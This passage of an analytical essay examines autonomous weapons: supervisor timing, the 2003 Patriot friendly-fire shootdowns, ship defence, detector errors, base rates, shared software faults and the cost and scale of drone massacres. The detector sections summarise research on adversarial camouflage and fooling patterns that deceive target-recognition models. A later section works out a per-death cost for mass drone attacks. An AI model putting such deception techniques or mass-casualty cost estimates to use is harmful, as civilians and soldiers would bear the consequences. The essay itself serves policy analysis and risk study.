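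A late veto can still limit the damage if the weapon attacks repeatedly. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the harm a faulty system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before a person corrects it. If a faulty gun fires at a new target every 10 seconds and its operator needs 27 seconds to stop it, it will attack three wrong targets. In Scharre's extreme case, a gun with no operator could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

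The condition applies only to weapons that attack unless someone stops them. If a weapon needs permission to attack, a slow supervisor causes a missed target instead of a wrongful death. Requiring permission is therefore safer for bystanders, but not for a crew under missile attack.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

If each decision takes 20 seconds to review and each weapon requires one decision every five minutes, one person can supervise at most 15 weapons (300 seconds ÷ 20 seconds).

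Even that assumes the supervisor never rests and the decisions arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, they form a queue. The average wait is *ρs* / 2(1 − *ρ*), where *s* is the review time and *ρ* is the share of the time that the supervisor is busy. With 10 weapons, the supervisor is busy two-thirds of the time, and a decision waits 20 seconds on average before the review starts. The review takes another 20 seconds, so the answer comes after 40 seconds on average, too late to stop a drone that hits in 36. With 14 weapons, the average wait is 140 seconds. With five, it is 5 seconds, and most vetoes would arrive in time.

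If only three seconds are available, one person can't properly supervise even a single weapon. Extra staff can review more decisions, but they can't make any one review shorter, because seven people can't split it into three-second parts. An army could instead tell its supervisors to spend three seconds on each decision. By the same arithmetic, one person could then cover 100 weapons, but few of those reviews would catch an error.

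The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has promised a network of AI agents that gives commanders information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports. Whether the Pentagon can keep that promise depends partly on how many decisions each officer faces in an hour.

### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where soldiers watch screens, and several missile launchers. Its computer tracks objects detected by the radar and classifies them as, for example, aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires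 unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's history of Patriot's automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles left operators too little time to handle every step. The Army was pleased with the results and began to rely on the mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, but his warning had no effect.

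On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The descending jet had met the computer's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because the programmers had based them on types from all over the world, not on the ones Iraq was known to have.

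The battery also sent the jet an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The Tornado didn't answer, most likely because the power supply to its equipment had failed without any warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

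The crew had a minute, three times the 20-second review in the example above, so in theory they had time to hold back. But they had almost no other information to check the symbol on the screen against, so studying it for longer wouldn't have told them much. Waiting might still have saved the jet, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and a crew that waits may die if the missile is real.

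Commanders then wanted a second check before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April this arrangement failed near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery did the same and decided it was under attack. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident. Hawley says radar interference had created a false track and there was no ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare.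 He either didn't know or had forgotten that the launchers were in automatic mode, so the first available one fired.

Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot missile located the jet with its own seeker and killed him. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, White had named American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns.

The Post says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas Hawley describes an order to get ready that accidentally set off a launch. Hawley's version is more detailed, and his team had read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew the system. But some of those documents are classified, so outsiders can't check his version. If he is right, the officer had the authority and the means to prevent the launch but didn't realise that his own order would cause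 it.

### What the inquiries and Hawley concluded

The investigators mostly didn't blame the crews. Central Command found that the soldiers who hit the Tornado were not negligent and had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command disciplined nobody over either shootdown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers in the second case violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre because he could have aborted the missile in flight, but Hawley thought this was hindsight.

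The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon on science, found a problem that no crew could have solved alone. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American batteries, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

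The batteries seem extremely reliable when judged by sorties, since they shot down only about one aircraft in every 20,000, but 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side, an alarmingly high share. The two measures give such different results because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a tiny chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile could produce a large share of the alarms. An operator who had watched the computer classify thousands of aircraft correctly had good reason to trust it, but less reason to trust it when it reported a missile.

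The board called the missile defence a substantial success overall. It criticised the electronic identification system, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and the weak data links that left batteries isolated. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

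Hawley agrees with the recommendation but doubts that operators can carry it out. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described their job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching for rare events, and long periods without trouble increase automation bias. Operators also lose the practice they need to take over when something goes wrong.

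The Army had made this worse by shortening training and putting inexperienced soldiers in key positions. In a briefing, the Army admitted that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had weakened, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley reported in 2017 that tests of upgraded software still produced similar incidents.

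*Machine Failing* (2024) goes further back, to how the Army bought the software. Soldiers usually try out a system only near the end of its development, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

Removing automation wouldn't end such mistakes. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one fighter jet is suspected of shooting them down, which would mean that a human pilot attacked them.

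Failing to fire can also kill far more people than firing wrongly. In 1991 a Scud missile killed 28 soldiers at an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it because of a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. After White's death, the Air Force required its specific permission for every Patriot shot, which Hawley says took the system out of the fight. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), an Iraqi missile's whole flight lasted between three and seven minutes, including the time a battery needed to detect it. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the batteries had to stop, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

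### Missile defence on ships

Warships are the hard case for requiring a person to approve every shot. Suppose an anti-ship missile flies five metres above the waves at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound. A radar 20 metres up can't detect it until it crosses the horizon, about 28 kilometres away, so the crew have a little over 90 seconds. That may be enough time to launch a longer-range missile or switch the ship's rapid-firing gun to automatic. But if the gun can reach only 1.5 kilometres, it has five seconds to destroy the missile, so a person can't take 20 seconds to review the shot. Without automatic fire the gun would be nearly useless, and the crew might die. Few people object to such guns, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have largely left them alone.

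The crew need automatic fire because they have so little time, but other features make it acceptable. The gun is fixed to the ship and covers only a small area, so the crew have a good idea of what it might hit. Its target class is narrow, because few harmless things fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. The crew can turn automatic fire on when they expect an attack and off again afterwards, so what they knew when they turned it on is probably still true when the gun fires. There are also usually few civilians nearby on the open sea. The crew therefore make their main judgement before the attack, when they have time.

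Patriot had the same justification as the ship's gun, since ballistic missiles also arrive too fast for careful review, but it lacked most of those features. Its missiles reached far beyond the battery, its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad, and its crews were on duty day and night for weeks while many friendly aircraft flew overhead.

Ships can lose these advantages too. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order to fire, but *Machine Failing* traces part of the mistake to the design of the ship's software. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit a second after the Houthis had fired drones and cruise missiles at its group. Like Patriot, the ship was operating among friendly aircraft, in this case jets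 returning to a carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many causes, including the equipment the crew relied on and the stress they were under.

Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because operators who insisted on checking each one would be overwhelmed. This argument is much weaker for weapons that search for targets. An incoming missile's speed sets the deadline for a ship's crew, but an army that sends a drone to hunt supply trucks can usually let it circle until somebody has looked at the video. Some targets leave quickly, such as a mobile rocket launcher that drives off minutes after firing, but minutes are enough for a 20-second review if the drone has a working radio link. If jamming has cut the link, the army has a reason other than speed to delegate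 the decision.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

When both sides use fast automated weapons, the weapons react to each other, and supervisors on both sides may be unable to keep up. Financial markets have already had this problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent.

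The two American market regulators published a joint explanation that September. One investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of a share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This increased the volume, so the selling program, still following its instructions, sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

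At 2.45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, some to a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a single share when its price moves too quickly. Foreign Policy (2018) points out that battlefields lack such fail-safes.

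The pause worked because every order for the contract went through the exchange's computers. The exchange could stop all the traders at the same moment, so nobody had to trust a rival to stop, and nobody lost money by stopping first. The traders had also accepted its rules in advance, and most did not want to keep selling at ridiculous prices.

Nobody can halt a battle between two armies the way an exchange can halt trading, or undo deaths afterwards the way the exchanges cancelled trades. Each army can switch off only its own weapons, and one that pauses for five seconds while its enemy keeps firing may lose a ship. Neither can check within seconds whether the other has stopped. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it needs hours or days to agree on one, any of its five permanent members can block it, and it cannot turn off a drone. The armies could agree on automatic pauses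 before a war and build them into their weapons, but each would have to trust the other's software without being able to inspect it.

A military can put a circuit breaker on its own weapons without anyone else's agreement. It could program a gun to stop after two engagements until an operator lets it continue, which would limit the damage from a fault. But an enemy who learned the rule could send two cheap decoys and attack during the pause. That risk would be much easier to accept for a drone that attacks trucks, where a pause would do little harm, than for a ship's gun, where another missile could hit the ship during the pause.

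## Errors, deception and the same fault in every copy

The less time a person has to check a target, the more they must rely on the software to recognise it correctly. Manufacturers can quote a test score, but the score only measures accuracy on the test images. In use, the software will also encounter objects that were not in the test, including some that belong to people trying to deceive it.

### Unfamiliar, damaged and disguised vehicles

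An object detector learns whatever features distinguish the labels in its training pictures. It may identify a tank by its turret and tracks, but if most of the tank pictures come from muddy training grounds, it may also rely on the mud. That shortcut fails when the army fights somewhere dry. A drone can also mistake a burnt-out tank for a working one and attack it, which gains nothing and may harm people stripping it for parts.

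In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, measured how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the footage. They ran it on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It named the type of vehicle correctly in 81 per cent of pictures from the first video and 88 per cent from the third, but only 45 per cent from the second. The sample is small, and the classifier had no special training on military vehicles, so a weapon maker should do better. But a gap that wide would be a problem at any level of accuracy, because nobody knows before a flight which video the conditions will resemble.

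Retraining helps a great deal on clear pictures and much less on obscured ones. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered pictures of 18 kinds of military vehicle with grey dots, streaks and bars to imitate snow, rain and obstacles. Retraining the last layer of a general model on 16 pictures of each kind raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. But the share of that accuracy the model kept in snow, averaged over every amount from none to total, fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before retraining and 32 per cent after it, a gain of about two percentage points, compared with 32 on clear pictures. Retraining the whole model preserved a larger share, though still less than the original model kept. All of the snow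 was simulated, and they ran each test once.

Camouflage does similar damage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle. On a 100-point measure of how accurately it identified and located vehicles, the detector scored 86.6 when they were uncamouflaged and 56.8 when they were under branches, nets or special coverings.

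Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing program to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6, so much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden objects. The program drew branches and nets well but had trouble with multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. When they tuned the program for that covering and used more of the pictures it produced, the detector did better against that covering but worse against camouflage overall.

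Stein and colleagues tested only one detector, on 303 camouflaged pictures, so the exact scores may not carry over to other systems. Their pictures were also mostly close-ups from the ground, where the vehicle is still easy to see. Vehicles often appear much smaller in a drone's camera. In the dataset for *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), the vehicles fill only about 0.014 to 0.031 per cent of the image. In a high-definition video frame, that would be a patch 17 to 25 pixels across.

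### Fooling the detector on purpose

Armies designed ordinary camouflage to fool human eyes, but an enemy can also design a pattern to fool the software. Fang, Gong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University did this in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026). They trained an image generator to repaint a vehicle in a photograph to match its surroundings without changing the vehicle's shape. Then they trained the generator further, rewarding changes that made a particular detector less confident. They also made a version for vehicles that move from place to place, which copies the look of something common in the kind of scene where the vehicle will be.

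The repainting cut a standard detection score by more than 38 per cent, and it also worked against detectors that Fang and colleagues had not used to design it. An enemy may therefore be able to fool a weapon without having a copy of its software. Most of this evidence comes from edited photographs, and Fang and colleagues call their results on physical objects only promising. Outside a photograph, dirt on the paint and changes in the light could weaken the effect.

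Hiding a tank makes a weapon miss, which is bad for the army that launched it but usually harmless to bystanders. Luring the weapon to a false target is more dangerous for bystanders. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers labelled patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Requiring higher confidence before an attack doesn't help against a false target that scores this high. An army could paint such a pattern on an empty shed to waste its enemy's drones, endangering anyone nearby.

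### When real targets are rare

A detector that works as well in war as it did in testing can still be wrong about most of its targets. Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. The detector finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles, which is 9. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 990, which is about 20. So about 29 vehicles are flagged, and 9 of them, or 31 per cent, are military.

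The detector has labelled 98 per cent of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. A broken detector that never flagged anything would score 99 per cent, so overall accuracy says almost nothing here. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* the share of those that the detector finds and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, the share of its targets that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

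The table keeps the same detector and changes only the traffic.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98% |

A manufacturer that tests the drone on pictures half of which show military vehicles will get the result in the bottom row and can honestly advertise it, but a commander who sends the drone over a busy road will get the result in the top row. She can improve the odds by choosing an area with little civilian traffic. If the enemy brigade leaves overnight, though, the same drone running the same software becomes much more dangerous to civilians on that road.

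To be right about nine in ten of the targets it picks on the busy road, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 1,000, a rate 20 times lower. Checking several video frames removes momentary errors, but a farm lorry that resembles an army truck will still resemble one in the next frame. A second kind of sensor, such as a heat camera, would help only if it made different mistakes.

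The rate of false alarms on civilian vehicles is therefore one of the most important facts about such a weapon, but military research often doesn't measure it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and army trucks into a single class called "vehicle". That was sensible for comparing ready-made civilian models, but the results can't show whether a weapon using one of them would attack a bus. The scores from the three TNO studies don't show this either, because they come from pictures of military vehicles.

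### One fault in a thousand weapons

Identical copies of a program tend to make identical mistakes. A common-mode failure is one fault that makes many copies of a system fail in the same way at the same time. Scharre's civilian example is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators together because they stood on low ground. His military example is the F-22 fighter's first Pacific deployment, when eight of the jets crossed the international date line and the computers on all eight shut down. Nobody had found the problem in testing. A ninth F-22 in reserve would not have helped, because its computers would have failed at the same line.

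Two hypothetical armies each carry out 1,000 engagements. In the first army, each engagement has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong. The army should expect 10 errors, usually between 4 and 16 and almost never more than 25. In the second army, the weapons work perfectly unless something triggers a fault that they all share, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening. This army has a 99 per cent chance of no errors and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000.

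Both armies expect 10 errors on average, but the second could have a hundred times as many. It would also probably look safer, because in 99 cases out of 100 it finishes with a perfect record, and its generals could easily conclude that they can deploy more of the weapons. A thousand engagements without an error are strong evidence that random faults are rare, but much weaker evidence that the weapons don't share a fault whose trigger hasn't yet occurred.

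Real weapons fall somewhere between these cases, and even a weak correlation between errors makes their total number much less predictable. If errors in any two engagements had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard deviation of that total would rise from about 3 errors to 22.

Scharre thinks human soldiers protect an army against such failures because they differ from one another. One soldier can make a terrible mistake, but thousands are very unlikely to make the same one. I think he is mostly right, though people also share maps, orders and training. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because intelligence officers had put a Yugoslav military office at the wrong address. The databases meant to catch such errors also had the embassy in the wrong place. Several checks failed together because they relied on the same bad information.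 Still, someone could correct the address before the next night's bombing.

A shared fault does more harm the more weapons are used before somebody notices it. An army that attacks ten vehicles a day and examines the results each evening might stop after ten mistakes. If it launches 1,000 drones without radio links in one night, it can't stop the rest after the first mistakes. An army could run different software on different drones so that one fault wouldn't affect them all. This would work well against a programming slip like the F-22's, but less well against deception, since the camouflage that Fang and colleagues designed against one detector also worked on others.

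### Predictable to the user, unpredictable to the enemy

Commanders need to know what an autonomous weapon will do, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre sees a dilemma in making it predictable, especially when such weapons fight each other. If the weapon follows a few clear rules, its user can easily predict what it will do, but an enemy who works out the rules can exploit them. A weapon that improvises is harder to exploit, but its user can no longer be sure how it will act.

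If a drone always attacks the largest vehicle in a column, an enemy who notices can put an old, empty lorry at the front of every column. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking" and mentions a London trader who may have exploited the predictable reactions of other firms' trading programs. American prosecutors charged the trader in 2015 with manipulating the market before the 2010 flash crash.

I think the dilemma is less strict than it first looks, because a commander and an enemy don't need to know the same things. A commander mainly needs to know the drone's limits: where it can go, for how long, and what kind of object it can attack. The enemy gains most from details such as the route or the features that trigger the detector. Designers could let a drone choose its route at random inside a fixed area, which would make it harder to ambush without making it more dangerous to a village outside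 that area. However, the details stay secret only until the enemy recovers an unexploded drone and reads its code, as Ukrainian specialists did in Zaporizhzhia. Fixed limits also have a military drawback, since a target can escape by leaving the area.

Testing gives the commander some evidence of how the weapon behaves within those limits, but ruling out rare errors takes a huge number of trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes fewer than one error in 10,000 attacks, testers would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a mistake. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials. Alblas and colleagues point out that the possible inputs to a vision model are essentially unlimited, so nobody can test them all. Testers also can't test the weapon against tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet.

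Autonomous weapons can also fail because of ordinary software errors. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce programming errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so it would still contain at least 2,000 errors, though most would probably be harmless. Systems that pass their tests separately can also fail when they are connected. CNA (2017), an American military research organisation, warned that persistent problems in connecting advanced US systems already raised the risk of killing civilians and friendly troops, and that autonomous systems could make this worse.

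Official estimates of rare failures also deserve some suspicion. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its engineers said about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles, including Challenger, in the program's 135 flights.

Narrow target classes help more than testing does, because they change what happens when the weapon fails. The Harpy, for example, homes in on radar signals. An enemy who learns which radars it attacks can switch them off, and the Harpy then misses its target without hitting something else, such as a bus. The enemy could also commit a serious crime by transmitting a copied radar signal from a hospital roof, which might draw the Harpy there.

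Limiting how long a weapon can fly also helps, because it has less time to come across a wrong target. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both could mistake a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one. Blanchard and colleagues list limits on duration among the possible technical safeguards, along with remote deactivation and geofencing, which means programming a weapon to stay inside a set area. A geofence works only if the drone measures its position correctly, and an enemy can send false satellite signals that lead it outside the area.

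Together, these limits can make a radar-hunting weapon predictable enough for a ten-minute mission over the sea, even if the enemy knows a good deal about it. They are not enough for a drone that has to search farmland for army trucks all afternoon, because its target class is broad, real targets are rare and the enemy has hours to deceive it. Letting the drone learn during the mission might help it see through disguises, but then nobody would have tested the version that attacks.

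### Finding and correcting the fault

Civilian AI can also have the same fault in every copy. In July 2015 two security researchers showed that they could take over a Jeep's brakes and transmission remotely, and within days the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million cars with the same weakness. The researchers had warned the company months earlier, nobody had been hurt, and owners had good reason to bring their cars in. Some civilian AI is harder to correct. For example, a company can't take back copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

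Investigators can also usually find out what went wrong. Records from the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg showed that its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then changed its label for her several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Federal investigators published these findings, so other companies building self-driving cars could check their own software for the same mistake.

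An army has good reasons to keep such findings secret. If it announced that its drones confuse white vans with missile launchers, the enemy would paint its launchers to look like something else or park them among white vans. But secrecy also keeps the findings from van drivers and from any allied army that uses the same detector. The wreckage often holds little evidence, and it may lie behind enemy lines. An army that never learns it hit a civilian van will count the strike as a success and use the same software again.

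Scharre notes that everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas a weapon has opponents who look for its faults and trigger them on purpose. A flaw that would cause one accident in a million hours by chance can cause one every night once the enemy knows about it. Armies can issue new software quickly to fix such flaws, but each hurried update may put a new fault in every drone.

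Human soldiers make many of the same recognition errors, and the base-rate problem with rare targets applies to them too. On 29 August 2021, American drone operators in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They mistook its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a bomber and his water containers for explosives. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Hours of live video didn't prevent the error, because the operators kept interpreting what they saw to fit what they already believed.

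People sometimes notice what no one told them to look for. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E crew launched a bomb at the reported position of a Serbian radar and steered it using the camera in the bomb's nose. Scharre recounts that twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and they saw the outline of what looked like a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A weapon designed to recognize only radars might not have attacked the church either, but a bomb flying to fixed coordinates would have hit it.

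The Kabul strike also shows how an error can come to light. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, but changed its account after journalists visited the house, spoke to the family and found security-camera footage of Ahmadi filling the containers with water. The military could check this evidence against its own video of the whole day. A drone searching without a radio link could not have sent back such video.

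## Scale: how many people a few operators could kill, and who could do it

Flying thousands of drones used to take thousands of pilots, and autonomous weapons remove that requirement. The best measure of this change is the number of deaths per person directing the attack. Total deaths are a worse measure because a large enough army can kill any number of people with rifles. Fleet size also affects the harm from software faults, since a fault in every copy of a drone's software does more damage in a fleet of thousands than in a fleet of ten.

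Deaths per attacker have varied enormously. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, about 200,000 people killed between 500,000 and 800,000 others, or about 2.5 to 4 each. The American bombers that burned Tokyo in March 1945 carried about 3,000 men and killed perhaps 100,000 people, or around 33 for each airman. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, or 157 each. The aircraft that bombed Hiroshima carried twelve men, and 70,000 to 140,000 people had died there by the end of 1945, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 for each man.

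Counting only a weapon's operators leaves out the people who built it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb. Builders matter for preventing an attack because the factories they work in are easier to find than a crew of twelve.

### Removing the pilot

A pilot can fly only one attack drone at a time, so 1,000 simultaneous attacks take 1,000 pilots. Ukraine says it used 117 smuggled drones to attack Russian air bases in June 2025 (Daily Maverick, 2025), and President Zelenskyy said that a matching number of operators took part.

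Last-mile guidance helps each pilot do more damage, but every drone still needs a pilot. If the software finds the target, people only have to prepare and launch the drones. Someone who needs two minutes for each could launch 15 in half an hour, so 67 people could make the 1,000 attacks. Those times are invented, but they illustrate how autonomy could save most of the labour, though people would still have to charge, load and transport every drone.

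Claims that one person can control hundreds of drones call for some caution. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed more than 200 fixed-wing drones under a single soldier's control, but the Hindustan Times notes that nobody has independently verified the claim. Intel flew 2,018 drones together in 2018, but drones in a light show follow a fixed choreography and don't have to find targets. In March 2025, CSIS described Ukraine's swarms, groups of drones that communicate and adapt to each other, as small-scale experiments. The number of people one operator could kill doesn't depend on that kind of coordination, because autonomous drones don't need pilots even if they don't communicate with each other.

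Requiring a person to approve each target limits the scale of killing only if each review takes long enough to be a real check. Israeli officers described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. At that rate, one person could approve 100,000 targets in about 556 hours, and 70 people could do it in one working day.

### What 100,000 deaths might cost

Aguirre has estimated the price of a massacre by very small armed drones built partly from smartphone components. He thinks mass production could bring them down to $100 each. He doubles that to cover delivery and assumes that half of the drones kill someone. If *u* is the price of a drone and *s* is the share that kill someone, the cost per death is

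2*u* / *s* = 2 × $100 / 0.5 = $400.

At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Aguirre compares this with nuclear weapons, which cost billions of dollars to develop, plus tens to hundreds of millions per warhead.

The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured for such a weapon. In the table, each varies by a factor of ten, and the doubling for delivery stays the same.

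| Price of a drone | Share that kill someone | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| $100 | 5% | 2 million | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $1,000 | 50% | 200,000 | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $1,000 | 5% | 2 million | $40,000 | $4 billion |

A rich criminal could afford the drones in the top row, while those in the bottom row would strain the defence budget of a small country. The number of drones matters at least as much as the money. Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, and at that rate it would need about five weeks to build the top row's drones and a full year to build the bottom row's. Filling an order of either size would take factories, suppliers and a workforce, and would be hard to hide.

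The 9/11 attacks were also cheap. The 9/11 Commission found that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, which is about $150 a death and less than half of Aguirre's figure. A lack of money therefore didn't keep terrorists from killing more people. Al-Qaeda needed 19 men willing to die, and the method stopped working once airlines reinforced cockpit doors and passengers started to fight back. A group with autonomous drones would need fewer committed people and wouldn't lose them in the attack.

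### Testing the estimate against Ukraine

The few available prices are mostly above $100. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone sells from $249, more than Aguirre allows for the whole weapon. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module from $150 and says it adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, which implies the drone costs $750 to $1,500. In early 2025 CSIS put the price of the company's module at $50 to $100. These parts go into drones that fly for kilometres and can disable a vehicle, so a palm-sized drone might cost less. But nobody has a real price for one, and $1,000 is the better guide to the price of a drone an attacker could buy now.

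CSIS found that guidance raised the share of successful drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and cut the number of drones needed for each target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent, since an army needs an average of about eight drones per success if 12 per cent of attacks succeed, and 1.3 if 75 per cent do.

How much AI guidance helps depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, according to CSIS. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that in 2024 a Ukrainian official gave the same range for manually controlled drones in general and predicted 80 per cent with AI. On those figures, guidance roughly doubles a pilot's success rate instead of multiplying it by four or more. The Fourth Law, which has a commercial interest because it sells the product, claims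 a gain of two to five times.

The 75 per cent hit rate in the Ukrainian attacks does not show that Aguirre's 50 per cent is cautious, because the two numbers measure different things. In the Ukrainian attacks, a person had already found and confirmed the target, and success meant landing within a "reasonable radius" of something like a tank or a trench. Aguirre's drone would have to find a person by itself, reach them and kill them.

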